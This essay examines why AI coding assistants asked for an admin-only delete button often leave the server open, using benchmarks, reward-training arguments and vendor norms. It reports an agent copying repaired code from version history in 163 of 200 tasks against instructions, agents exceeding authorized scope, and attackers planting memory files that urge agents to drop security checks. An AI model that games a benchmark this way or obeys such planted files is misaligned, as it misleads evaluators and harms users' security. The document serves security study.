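```

A component test renders the component with made-up data and never contacts the server, so it would pass even if the application had no server. The table shows the results of the three checks for each combination of button and endpoint.

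| | Endpoint refuses members | Endpoint accepts any logged-in user |
|---|---|---|
| **Button hidden from members** | All three checks pass. Maya can't delete project 42. | All three checks pass. Maya can delete project 42. |
| **Button visible to everyone** | The admin can delete, but the other two checks fail. Maya can't delete project 42. | The admin can delete, but the other two checks fail. Maya can delete project 42. |

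The results of the checks vary by row, but whether Maya can delete varies by column. The safe application at the bottom left fails the checks, and the unsafe one at the top right passes them.

If members can see the delete button, a tester logged in as a member can click it and find out whether the server allows the deletion. Hiding the button prevents this, so the change meant to restrict deletion also makes the open endpoint harder to discover by hand.

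Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, doesn't reveal the missing check either. A test that deletes an item as an admin runs every line of the unguarded endpoint, and the missing check has no lines to count as untested.

### The negative test

A negative test confirms that the application refuses something. This one separates the two columns:

```js
test("a member can't delete a project", async () => {
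  const project = await createProject("Website");
  const maya = await logIn("maya", "member");

  const response = await fetch(`${SERVER}/api/projects/${project.id}`, {
    method: "DELETE",
    headers: { Cookie: maya.cookie },
  });

  expect(response.status).toBe(403);
  expect(await db.projects.find(project.id)).toBeTruthy();
});
```

The test creates a project, logs in as a member and sends the delete request without opening the page. It expects exactly 403, because a 401 or 404 would suggest a failed login or a wrong address rather than a permission check. The last line checks the database, in case the endpoint returns 403 but deletes the project anyway. With row-level security, only that line is useful, because the status code doesn't show whether the deletion was refused. The admin's test is still needed, because a server that refuses everyone would pass this one.

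A test for the missing check is short, but someone who reads the request as being about the interface has no reason to write it. A tester who turns "only admins should see the delete button" into a test will look for a button. If the assistant writes both the code and the tests, it applies the same interpretation to both, so passing tests only confirm that the code matches that interpretation. A demonstration for a client or a manager doesn't reveal the missing check either, because people demonstrate an application by using its screen.

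### A benchmark scored by clicking

Some evaluations of coding models also judge applications only by what happens on the page. Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 descriptions of web applications for *Vibe Code Bench*, 50 of them for the test set, and had 16 models build the applications from scratch. An AI agent then used each application in a browser, following set workflows such as signing up, publishing a post and deleting it. The best model tested, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed an average of 61.8% of an application's workflows.

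A project's set-up can leave an assistant with little to look at except interface files, as the prompt for building the applications shows. The prompt specifies Supabase as the backend and lays out folders for components, pages and other browser code. It also includes an optional server folder, with the instruction to "only create backend services for truly necessary cases", mainly for services such as payments that need a secret key.

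In a project list with this layout, `ProjectList.jsx` would contain both the delete button and the command that deletes a project. An assistant that searches the files for the deletion code returns to the component it was already editing. It won't see an unguarded endpoint, because the missing rule belongs in the database.

The benchmark's own agents face less of this risk. Their prompt gives them tools for changing the database, including one that reports missing row-level security policies. It also requires them to write such policies, save database changes in the project's files and never turn row-level security off. The risk is greater for an assistant that later works on a similar project without these instructions, especially if the earlier policies exist only in the database.

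The benchmark tests authorization only where it is visible on the screen. One of its applications, a small social network called Zeeter, is described as letting members edit and delete only their own posts. The workflow meant to verify this uses a single account for all eight steps. The browser agent creates a post, edits it, deletes it and confirms that it is gone. It never tries to delete another member's post, so an application that let any member delete any post would pass.

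In another workflow, the browser agent does try forbidden actions. It signs out, then attempts to like a post, comment on it and follow its author. Each step passes if the application blocks the action or asks the visitor to sign in. An application can pass using only code in the browser, without any rule in the database. Tran and colleagues say they did not evaluate security vulnerabilities.

Their analysis of failed workflows suggests that the score favors loose policies. In 14.8% of the failures, the application blocked something it should have allowed, most commonly because of a faulty row-level security policy. Another 20.4% were "authorization issues", which also meant too little access, such as a broken login or a user who couldn't get the right role. The score therefore penalizes policies that are too strict but doesn't detect ones that are too loose unless a workflow happens to try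 the forbidden action through the page.

Three human reviewers repeated the workflows on 18 applications and agreed with the chosen browser agent on about 86% of steps. Like the agent, they had no access to the code or the browser's console, so their agreement supports the agent's judgment of what is on the page but provides no evidence about whether the applications were secure.

Models that used the browser more while building also scored higher (correlation 0.72). Using the browser will reveal buttons that don't work but, like the tester's three checks, it won't reveal an open database table.

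### What separate security tests find

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) compares how security benchmarks detect flaws, and reports that one of them, Asleep, relies on CodeQL and manual inspection. CodeQL found no permission flaws in the test by Duarte and colleagues, so automatic scanning alone would probably not catch the missing check behind the delete button. Running the code and trying to delete something as a non-admin is more promising.

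Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes that does this for 186 feature requests in real open-source Python projects. Each project once had a vulnerable version of the feature, which its programmers later repaired. The researchers turned that history into a task in four steps:

1. They found the commit that repaired the flaw and went back to the version just before it.
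2. An AI agent removed the code of the vulnerable feature.
3. Another agent wrote a request for the feature, based on the removed code. The request describes what the feature should do and doesn't mention security.
4. The coding agent under test implemented the request. The researchers then ran the project's functional tests and, separately, the security tests that came with the repair.

SusVibes accepted a task only if its tests gave the expected results on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both the functional and the security tests. The original vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. Every task therefore includes a known case in which vulnerable code and safe code both pass the functional tests, which average 67 per task. Because SusVibes selected tasks for this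 property, it can't show how often functional tests miss flaws in general.

They also checked the security tests by hand and rewrote those that depended on details of the original fix, so that a safe solution with a different design could pass.

Of the 12 combinations of framework and model, SWE-agent (an open-source framework for coding agents) with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, in 57.0% of tasks. Its code was both working and secure in only 11.8% of tasks, so about 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. No combination did much better on security. The highest score was 12.9%, for SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, which produced working code in only 37.1% of tasks.

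One task was to write the function that Django, a Python web framework, uses to compare a typed password with the stored one. Claude's version returned immediately if the account had no usable password. The repaired version first performs a dummy comparison, so the reply takes about as long as usual. Without this delay, an attacker can time the replies to find out which usernames exist. Both versions give the same answers, so a test that checks only the answer can't distinguish them.

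Most SusVibes tasks concern flaws like this one rather than missing permissions. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) later counted, in *SecureVibe*, only 13 of the 186 tasks that involve access control, which is too few to estimate how often agents leave out a role check.

SusVibes also gives each agent a single request. Jha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, criticize security benchmarks for mostly judging individual turns and overlooking repeated sessions. Such tests don't cover a user who asks for a delete button one week and asks for it to be admin-only the next.

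### Security hints

The 11.8% score came from runs in which the agent already had a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two more specific prompts with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, the agent chose the weakness types that seemed relevant from a CWE catalogue list, then wrote the code with them in mind. The other prompt named the weakness that the task tested for. The task counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

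| Prompt | Working solutions | Working and secure solutions |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% (106 tasks) | 11.8% (22 tasks) |
| Agent chooses the likely weaknesses | 50.0% (93 tasks) | 14.5% (27 tasks) |
| Prompt names the weakness | 55.4% (103 tasks) | 15.1% (28 tasks) |

The hints raised the security score by about 3 percentage points but lowered the functionality score by up to 7. The security gains amount to five or six tasks, so much of them could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the agent sometimes concentrated on security and neglected ordinary requirements. When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it picked an average of 7.2 per task, although a typical task had only one, and it still often missed the right one.

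Wang and colleagues prepared hints at four levels of detail and also found that naming the weakness barely improved security. Hints with concrete inputs and the expected safe behavior helped more. They concluded that the difficulty lies in turning a category into a specific threat to the code at hand. For the project list, the category is "Missing Authorization" and the specific threat is that a logged-in member sends a DELETE request for project 42, which is what the negative test tries.

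### Newer scores

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, has tested newer models on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports the latest results. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 produced working code in 87.2% of tasks and code that was both working and secure in 37.4%. Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so in 82.1% and 34.1%. The original scores are therefore out of date, but more than half of the working solutions from these newer agents were still vulnerable.

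The next table covers one product, Claude Code, running several different models. It combines figures from Haynes with older ones from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Model in Claude Code | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
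| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Models can evidently get better at writing working code without getting better at writing secure code, and vice versa. From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the share of solutions that worked rose by 33 percentage points, while the share of those that were secure hardly changed. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the reverse happened.

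Differences of a few points mean little here. In April, *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reported scores of 81.0% and 8.4% for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and Endor Labs later revised both. Cheating also complicated the results, because the projects' version history contains the repaired code. SWE-agent with Opus 4.6 looked it up in 163 of 200 tasks despite instructions not to. Endor Labs discards results that it attributes to such copying.

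### When functional tests set the reward

Developers also use tests to train coding models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score comes only from functional tests, and none of them checks that the server rejects a delete request from a non-admin, an attempt that leaves the endpoint open scores as high as one that restricts it to admins.

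A widely used method called GRPO shows how this works. It compares each attempt's reward *r* with those of the other attempts in its group and computes an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model attempts the admin-only delete button eight times during training. In six attempts, admins can delete projects and members see no button, so each earns a reward of 1. The other two don't work and earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each working attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failed one about −1.73. If only three of the six working attempts include a role check on the server, training still reinforces all six equally.

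A role check can lower the reward. If one of the failed attempts compared the role with "Admin" instead of "admin", it locked out the real admins, and training strongly discourages it. An attempt without a check can't fail in this way. But if the task's tests require a 403 for members, the check raises the functional score, so the problem depends on which tests the developers include.

Published research documents part of this account. Wang and colleagues review earlier methods for coding agents and find that they mainly optimize for completing the requested function. In their own training, they add security tests to the reward. Zhao and colleagues also describe methods that use test results as rewards.

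The same may be true of the leading commercial models, but this is conjecture. Compagna argues that these models had plenty of feedback on whether code works and little on whether it is secure, because vulnerable code usually causes no visible error until someone exploits it. He thinks this is why functional scores had risen so much faster than security scores, but he has no data on how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google reward their models. If Anthropic added security to its training, that could explain the later jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, but the scores alone can't show that it did.

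Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller and less secure model, on SusVibes tasks for which both had produced working code. Qwen was less than half as likely as Sol to plan and test for the hidden security requirement, and the researchers describe it as stopping once the functional tests passed.

More security testing wasn't enough by itself, though. In Sol's 166 working solutions, tests aimed at the relevant flaw correlated with slightly better security (0.20), while security testing of any kind correlated with slightly worse security (−0.19). Testing the project list's search box for SQL injection, for example, doesn't check whether Maya can delete project 42. These correlations may partly reflect task difficulty, and Sol itself labeled which runs contained security tests.

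The comparison also can't show that functional rewards taught Qwen to stop early, because the two models differ in size and in many other ways. None of the training runs Wang and colleagues report used a reward from functional tests alone, so those runs don't isolate its effect either.

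## Should an assistant infer the server-side rule?

Someone who asks for an admin-only delete button and then tries out the application will probably not discover that the endpoint is open. The case for an assistant closing it unasked has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people who say that only admins should see the delete button mean that only admins may delete projects.
2. The assistant knows that hiding the button doesn't stop anyone from deleting projects.
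3. The user often can't notice that the server-side check is missing.
4. Adding the check costs little.
5. The assistant should therefore add the check, or at least say that it is missing.

An assistant can be less sure of what the user meant when it mentions a missing server-side check than when it adds one, because mentioning it takes one sentence and doesn't change the server. If the assistant knows about a gap the user can't see and thinks the user might care, it has a good reason to mention it. To add the check, it also needs to be fairly confident that the user wants to stop members from deleting projects.

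### Doubts about the premises

Nobody has measured how often people intend the capability reading, so the word "most" is a guess. The argument could still hold if the share were smaller, because an unwanted check annoys people until someone removes it, while a company can lose its projects through an open endpoint. The premise is also specific to actions like deletion, so the argument doesn't justify adding a check for the upgrade banner.

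It is also unclear what an assistant "knows" while it edits a component. A model may explain the flaw correctly when asked and still miss it during the edit. Whether the assistant knew matters more for assigning blame than for design, because an assistant that could have found the problem with a little prompting can be expected to do better, and its developers can make it check.

A programmer who reads every changed line could notice the omission, and some platforms look for flaws themselves. According to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, Lovable says every project gets a free security scan before publication and developers decide whether to act on the recommendations. But a scan only helps people who understand its results. Dor Zvi, who runs the security company Red Access, said in Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) that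 his mother builds apps with Lovable and that he doesn't think "she will think about role-based access".

A large scan suggests that many owners are in her position. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that Crissy Field, a German security firm, examined 34,545 Lovable projects that store their data with Supabase. Of these, 24,664 returned database records to a visitor who hadn't logged in. Some owners presumably want certain records to be public, such as a restaurant's menu. But email addresses were readable on 7,403 sites, and those owners probably hadn't all seen the problem and accepted it.

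How much code and computing time a permission check needs depends on the application. In Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck*, Alex Stamos recalls that access control used more computing resources than anything else when he was Facebook's chief security officer, because Facebook had to work out which data each user could see before serving it. The project list only has to check one role before a rare action, which takes three lines of code and almost no computing time.

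Stamos is more worried about applications in which the browser connects directly to the database. He says developers can do this correctly, but the odds of doing so are "extremely low". His warning weakens the fourth premise for a project list on Supabase, where the assistant has to write row-level security rules and stop members from editing their own roles. It also means that a user without training is even less likely to get the rules right alone.

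### Staying within the request

Many users want an assistant to change only what they asked it to change. Every additional change is one more thing to review, and a programmer who asked for a hidden button may be annoyed to find edits in a server file that a colleague maintains. There may be reasons for the existing behavior that the assistant can't see. An assistant that acts on what it thinks people really want could also justify almost any change.

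AI developers reported in 2026 that exceeding authorized scope was one of their agents' safety failures. If developers teach agents that a good purpose excuses unrequested actions, agents might take such actions in tasks beyond adding role checks.

But whether the server-side check is an unrequested action depends on what the user meant. On the capability reading, the user wanted only admins to be able to delete projects, so an assistant that leaves the endpoint open hasn't finished the job. The check is an extra only on the interface reading, where the user asked just to change who sees the button. The scope objection doesn't show which reading is right, but it does give an unsure assistant a reason to ask the user or leave a note rather than change the server.

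The objection also confuses the changes that the user asked for with the things that the agent has permission to touch. If the user has given an agent the whole project to edit, a role check in the project's server code stays within the agent's permissions, appears in the list of changes, and is easy to undo. The agent would exceed its permissions if it found an administrator's password in a file and used it to change the company's live database.

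In a Supabase project, writing a server-side rule and putting it into effect can be closely linked steps. A new policy for the `projects` table has no effect while it sits in a file, but it affects every user as soon as someone applies it to the live database. An agent could reasonably write the policy without asking and wait for approval before applying it.

The user's rule also limits what the assistant should change. It covers every endpoint that deletes projects but not those that rename them. If another endpoint lets members rename each other's projects, the assistant should mention it and leave it unchanged.

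### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish general norms that bear on this choice. In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution for Claude that describes how it wants the model to think and behave. According to the constitution, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider the user's underlying goals as well as the immediate request. Claude should also respect standards that users wouldn't think to state, such as not switching to another programming language.

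In an example similar to the delete button, Anthropic says that a user who asks Claude to fix a bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Anthropic also says that a good professional stays within what they have been asked and authorized to do and is honest about what they did and didn't do.

If the open endpoint counts as a separate bug, this example favors hiding the button and telling the user about the endpoint. If closing the endpoint is part of the request, Claude should close it. An implicit standard could also require a server-side check, since few people who want a permission would accept one that any member can bypass. The constitution thus leaves Claude to judge whether to add the check, but noticing the endpoint and not mentioning it would be hard to reconcile with any of these passages.

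OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. In the late-2025 version, OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent behind an instruction and make choices that the person who gave it would find reasonable. It also expects agents to act within a scope agreed with the user. This scope can cover which side effects are acceptable and which decisions need the user's approval.

For the project list, the part about intent favors adding the server-side check, because most people making this request would probably find it reasonable. The part about side effects matters if the assistant discovers that a nightly script uses the same endpoint. The check would then stop a script that works today, so the assistant should ask before adding it.

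These documents describe the companies' aims, and a model can fall short of them. They also can't settle what a particular user meant, which is the hard part of the delete-button case.

### Guessing wrong

An assistant that adds a server-side check can lock out project owners or break a scheduled job. People usually notice these mistakes sooner than a missing check, because owners who get an error message complain. But a scheduled job can fail every night for weeks before anyone reads its log. An agent repairing the mistake can also do harm if it removes the whole check instead of adding an exception for owners.

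There is little evidence on how often models write permission rules that are too strict, but one experiment tested how well a model preserves the conditions in a rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had Claude translate 372 rules from English into Rego. Rego is a language for permission rules that a separate program, Open Policy Agent, evaluates when an application asks whether to allow something. For example, the rule that patients may view their own prescriptions could look like this:

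```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.subject.role == "patient"
  input.action == "view"
  input.resource.type == "prescription"
  input.resource.owner == input.subject.id
}
```

The last condition checks ownership. Without it, any patient could read every other patient's prescriptions, and the code would still run without an error.

The researchers compared two ways of producing such code with the same model. The single-shot baseline gave Claude the English rule and one fixed prompt. The other method was a pipeline with several steps:

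1. Claude splits the rule into its parts, including who may act, the action, the resource and any conditions.
2. The pipeline compares these parts with a list of the roles, actions and resources that the organization uses.
3. Claude writes the Rego code from the parts.
4. Other programs compile the code and check its style. If the English rule contains a phrase like "their own records", the pipeline also looks for an ownership condition.
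5. Claude gets any errors back and corrects the code, up to three times.
6. The pipeline runs tests of what the rule should allow and what it should refuse.

The baseline returned code for only 77 of the 372 rules, and its code passed every check for 57 rules (15.3% of all 372). The pipeline's code passed every check for 50.3% of all 372. The next table covers only the 77 rules for which both methods produced code.

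| What the English rule contains | Rules | Missing from the baseline's code | Missing from the pipeline's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ownership condition, such as "their own records" | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0 |
| A status condition, such as "pending" | 9 | 4 (44%) | 0 |
| A prohibition | 8 | 5 (63%) | 1 (13%) |

The 60% is a very rough estimate because it is based on only five ownership rules. A rule without its ownership condition is too loose and gives people access to records that belong to others, so the figure isn't evidence that assistants lock out owners. The danger is that an assistant adds a check that still lets too many people through, and the user believes the problem is solved.

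The test results are weak evidence of the opposite mistake, refusing access that should be allowed. Of the baseline's 77 policies, 11 failed the test for access they should allow, and only 3 failed the test for access they should refuse. But tests of permitted access are harder to write because every condition has to hold at once, so some of the 11 failures may be faults in the tests.

The task was also easier than the delete-button case in one respect, because the English rules stated their ownership conditions. The baseline still lost three of the five. "Only admins should see the delete button" doesn't mention owners, so the pipeline's search for phrases like "their own" would find nothing, and an assistant would have to learn about owners from the application itself.

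A permission check can refuse legitimate users and also let in people it should block. TechRadar describes an educational app built with Lovable in which the security researcher Taimur Khan found inverted logic. The check refused logged-in users, while people who hadn't logged in could view user data and delete accounts. Khan says the app exposed more than 18,000 user records.

An assistant can reduce the risk of a wrong guess by finding out what currently uses the endpoint. For the project list, it can search the code for `/api/projects/`. If only the delete button sends deletions there, an admin-only check is unlikely to break anything. If the settings menu does too, owners may need an exception. But the search can miss a script that someone keeps on their own computer, so some risk of a wrong guess remains.

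### Who is responsible for the permission

One could argue that permissions are the user's job, even if adding the check would help. Lovable took this position in May 2026 after Red Access reported that thousands of AI-built apps were exposing private information. According to Futurism, a technology news site, the company told Wired that "how an app is configured is ultimately the creator's responsibility".

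Red Access told Axios it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. One was a hospital's app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that users choose whether an app is public and that it is "expected behavior" for people to be able to open a public app. Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public.

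These apps were open to everyone, so the findings don't show how many lacked a role check. But the companies' reply would also apply to Maya's deletion of project 42. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) make users "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using any AI Output". Lovable also charges for AI actions that produce wrong results and have to be redone, unless the law requires otherwise. A user who discovers the open endpoint later may therefore have to pay for the repair.

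Replit's *Shared responsibility model* gives a more detailed justification. It makes Replit responsible for the platform and for providing security controls, and users responsible for configuring those controls. Access control is one of a few tasks assigned to users alone, because these tasks "depend on context only you have". Replit can't know, for example, whether a company's members should be allowed to delete projects. It therefore advises users to read the agent's code, especially around logins and data, and to tell the agent who should have access to which functions.

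This is a good reason for users to decide who may delete projects, but a weaker one for making them responsible for where the application enforces that decision. Someone who types "only admins should see the delete button" probably believes they have told the agent who may delete projects. They haven't said that the server must refuse everyone else, but that requirement doesn't depend on anything only the user knows. If the company later shares the application with a second company, Replit's point applies again, because the assistant can't know whether one company's admins may delete the other's projects.

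Deng and colleagues call the general problem "responsibility misalignment". The agent does most of the design and programming, while many products still leave the security review to the user. They consider users without security expertise poorly placed to judge design choices or find flaws in the code. Making such users responsible in a company's terms doesn't give them the ability to do the review.

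Companies' security claims also matter, because a customer who remembers being promised a secure website has little reason to look for an open endpoint. Semafor reports that in April 2025 Lovable told users on X that the websites they built with it were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while acknowledging that a badly configured Supabase database can expose data.

Cybernews reported that Lovable, responding to Crissy Field's scan, said the exposed data reflected a wider setup problem among Supabase users. That may well be true, since anyone can forget row-level security. But Lovable almost always stores an app's data with Supabase, so the company knows, as many of its users don't, that the apps it generates will need row-level security rules.

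The dispute over responsibility is mostly about who should answer for a loss, and it leaves open what the assistant should do before one occurs. Even if a contract requires the customer to inspect a builder's work, the builder should still fit the lock the customer ordered.

### Four responses

An assistant that has found the open endpoint can add the server-side check and hide the button, ask the user first, hide the button and tell the user that the endpoint is still open, or hide the button and say nothing.

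Asking the user helps only if they can answer the question. Someone who has never heard of server-side authorization can't say whether they want it, but they know their company's rules, so they can answer "Should members be able to delete projects in any other way?" Similarly, most people wouldn't recognize the problem from a note such as "consider hardening the endpoint." A plainer note would be "Members no longer see the button, but any member can still delete every project."

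Research suggests that asking for clarification helps, but that assistants don't reliably recognize when to ask. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from descriptions of real programming problems and let agents question a simulated user who had the full description. The agents solved more problems when they got the missing details by asking. But the models, now well over a year old, had difficulty distinguishing incomplete descriptions from complete ones.

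The delete button request may be even harder for an assistant because it looks complete. It names a button and a group of people, and the assistant can carry it out without needing more information. The simulated user also had all the answers, while a real user may never have considered whether members could delete projects without the button.

A small calculation shows how the best response depends on the situation. All the numbers in it are invented. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants to stop members from deleting projects, and let *a* be the probability that such a user understands a note about the gap and asks for the repair. The costs are as follows:

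- Leaving the endpoint open against the user's wishes costs $100, for example because there is a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss.
- Adding a check that the user didn't want costs $20, mostly in failed jobs and complaints.
- Answering a question costs $3 of the user's time and always reveals what the user wants.
- Reading a note costs $1, and asking for the repair costs another $2.

The expected cost of each response is then:

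- Add the check: 20 × (1 − *p*)
- Ask first: 3
- State the gap: 1 + *p* × (2*a* + 100 × (1 − *a*))
- Say nothing: 100 × *p*

The table applies these formulas to four situations, with the lowest cost in each row in bold.

| Situation | *p* | *a* | Add the check | Ask first | State the gap | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company owner who doesn't program asks for the admin-only button | 90% | 50% | **$2.00** | $3.00 | $46.90 | $90.00 |
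| The same owner asks, but a script in the project deletes old projects from a member's account | 60% | 50% | $8.00 | **$3.00** | $31.60 | $60.00 |
| A designer is working on the layout, and an engineer reads every note | 20% | 100% | $16.00 | $3.00 | **$1.40** | $20.00 |
| Someone asks for an upgrade banner that only free users see | 1% | 50% | $19.80 | $3.00 | $1.51 | **$1.00** |

The note is risky for the company owner because half of such users don't act on it. Deng and colleagues distrust warnings for a similar reason, and recommend that the agent not complete a task while a known risk is unresolved. For the designer, the note has the least downside of the possible responses because an engineer will deal with it if necessary.

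The banner's row overstates the harm of saying nothing, since a paying user seeing the banner does less than $100 worth of harm. Saying nothing is also harmless if the assistant has confirmed that the server already refuses non-admins.

With these costs, adding the check is cheaper than asking whenever *p* is above 85%. If a wrong refusal cost $200 instead of $20, perhaps because the script also prepares the company's invoices, *p* would have to be above 98.5%. An agent that works overnight may have to wait until morning for an answer, and if that delay raised the cost of asking to $30, adding the check would be the cheapest response even for the owner whose project contains the script.

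The assistant can also add the check and tell the user, for example: "Only admins can delete projects now. The server refuses everyone else, including the script that runs every night." Suppose reading this costs $1 and lets the user undo an unwanted check early enough to reduce the damage from $20 to $5. The expected cost for the company owner falls from $2.00 to $1.50. If the project contains the script, it falls from $8.00 to $3.00, the same as the expected cost of asking.

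## Ways to get the server-side check written and tested

A user can spare the assistant most of the guesswork by describing the deletion instead of the button. For the project list, the request might become:

> Only a project's owner or an admin of the company it belongs to may delete it. The server must apply this rule to every way of deleting a project, including deleting several at once. If anyone else tries, the server must refuse and keep the project. Show the delete button only to people who may use it. Add tests that a member's request fails and that requests from an admin and an owner succeed.

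| Part of the rule | Words in the request | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "Only admins" | An endpoint that accepts any login |
| Action | "may delete" | A condition that affects only who sees the button |
| Object | "projects that belong to their own company" | An admin who deletes another company's projects |
| Exception | "A project's owner may also delete it" | A check that locks owners out |
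| Routes | "every way of deleting a project" | A second endpoint without the check |
| Refusal | "must refuse and keep the project" | A server that replies 403 and deletes the project anyway |

Someone who has never heard of a server can get most of this with two sentences: "Only admins may delete projects. Nobody else should be able to delete one in any other way, even without using this page." File names and technical steps are better left out, since the detailed technical prompt in Deng and colleagues' replay brought back more flaws than the short one. An explicit rule can still fail, as it did in some of Ong and Vikati's Next.js runs.

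### Three prompts with more and more about security

Infinum's *Security Gaps in Vibe-Coded Applications* is the closest thing to a test of such wording, though it is informal. A tester at the company built three applications with Google's Gemini Pro, including more about security in each successive prompt, and then attacked them.

The first application was a project tracker. Its prompt specified "an API that distinguishes between user and admin permissions" and didn't mention security. The server distinguished the two roles but didn't verify the information the browser sent. The registration request contained a `role` field, and anyone who changed its value from "user" to "admin" became an admin. Later requests carried the user's ID number and role in headers filled in by the browser. No endpoint checked ownership, so any logged-in user could read, change or delete everyone's data.

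This prompt was about the API rather than a button, but the result was still unprotected. The prompt named two roles without saying what either could do or what the server should refuse. The longer request above is clearer about that, but it also doesn't say how the server should determine the caller's role. A user who knows about this problem could add, "Take the role from the server's own records, never from anything the browser sends."

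The second prompt, for a document portal, described security as "critically important" throughout the application. Gemini added signed login tokens, limits on login attempts and checks on uploaded files. The tester found in less than five minutes that the server accepted any file the sender labeled a PDF. Infinum doesn't mention a missing role check here, but it does mention predictable secrets, which can make a role check useless. If the server reads the role from a signed token and the signing key is a guessable placeholder such as `your_ultra_secure_random_string_here`, a member can sign a token that makes her an admin.

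For the third application, a site for collectors, the prompt told the model to use OWASP's testing guide and to review all the code a second time. The tester praised the site's authorization but found flaws elsewhere, such as exported spreadsheets that could contain harmful formulas.

The improvement fits Deng and colleagues' finding that the phrase "ready for production" and a security-hardening skill each prevented more than half of the recurring flaws. But the three applications did different things, the third used Python instead of JavaScript, and the tester had to fix parts of its code by hand. Each prompt was used for only one application, so the better authorization could also be luck. Infinum sells penetration tests, which it recommends to anyone who builds software this way.

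### Requirements that apply to every task

A team can also write its rules down once. Many agents read a memory file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, at the start of every session. For the project list, it could contain this:

> When a request says who should see a control that changes or exposes data, apply the same restriction on the server. If that might block someone who has access now, ask first.

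Research on memory files hasn't yet tested instructions like this. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) studied harmful files of the kind an attacker might slip into a project. The files presented removing defensive checks as good engineering, in a mild version and a forceful one. Claude Code and a second agent, OpenCode, run with two different models, completed 36 C and C++ programming tasks with and without the files.

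The files changed the share of secure solutions by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. In 30 of 204 pairs of solutions, only one solution was secure. In 15 of those 30, it was the one written with the harmful file.

This is weak evidence about the effect of a protective file. The agents ran each task only once, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. A solution counted as insecure if it didn't compile or if a known input still crashed it, so the test would not detect a missing role check. Agents may also resist bad advice more than good advice. OpenCode's models sometimes identified the file of bad advice as an attack in their reasoning, but the code they then wrote was not reliably safer.

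Claude Code mentioned the project's CLAUDE.md file in about two thirds of its final messages, for example: "As the project's CLAUDE.md asks, I added no extra null or bounds checks". Users can therefore often see which instruction shaped the code.

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tested protective requirements, and selected them separately for each task:

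1. The agent sends the task description and a risk level to a separate program.
2. The program matches words in the description to groups of requirements from a security manual that Farinha wrote.
3. It returns the matching requirements, such as "general validation of external input", without any example code.
4. The agent writes the code under an instruction to apply them.

Farinha used two benchmarks. DualGauge has short Python tasks, and a language model judges the test results. BaxBench tasks require complete server programs, which are tested with attacks while they run. In the BaxBench run shown here, one agent retrieved the requirements and a separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the code. The last column shows results for a prompt that lists the weaknesses BaxBench will test, which a real user couldn't know.

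| Result | No requirements | Selected requirements | Tested weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passes all security tests | 26 of 59 (44.1%) | 46 of 59 (78.0%) | – |
| DualGauge: passes all functional tests | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 | – |
| DualGauge: passes both | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 | – |
| BaxBench: works | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| BaxBench: works and is secure | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 23 of 28 |
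| BaxBench: secure share of working programs | 65% | 86% | 85% |

The rise in DualGauge's security results is too large to be chance. The BaxBench rise from 65% to 86% overstates the improvement, because it comes almost entirely from a drop in the number of working programs. Only one more program was both working and secure. Neither benchmark showed a significant increase in solutions that passed both functional and security tests.

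Some of the lost programs were merely stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1". Another rejected a login request because it contained a field not listed in the specification. That rule is sensible because it stops a member from adding `role: "admin"` when she edits her display name, but here it locked out legitimate users.

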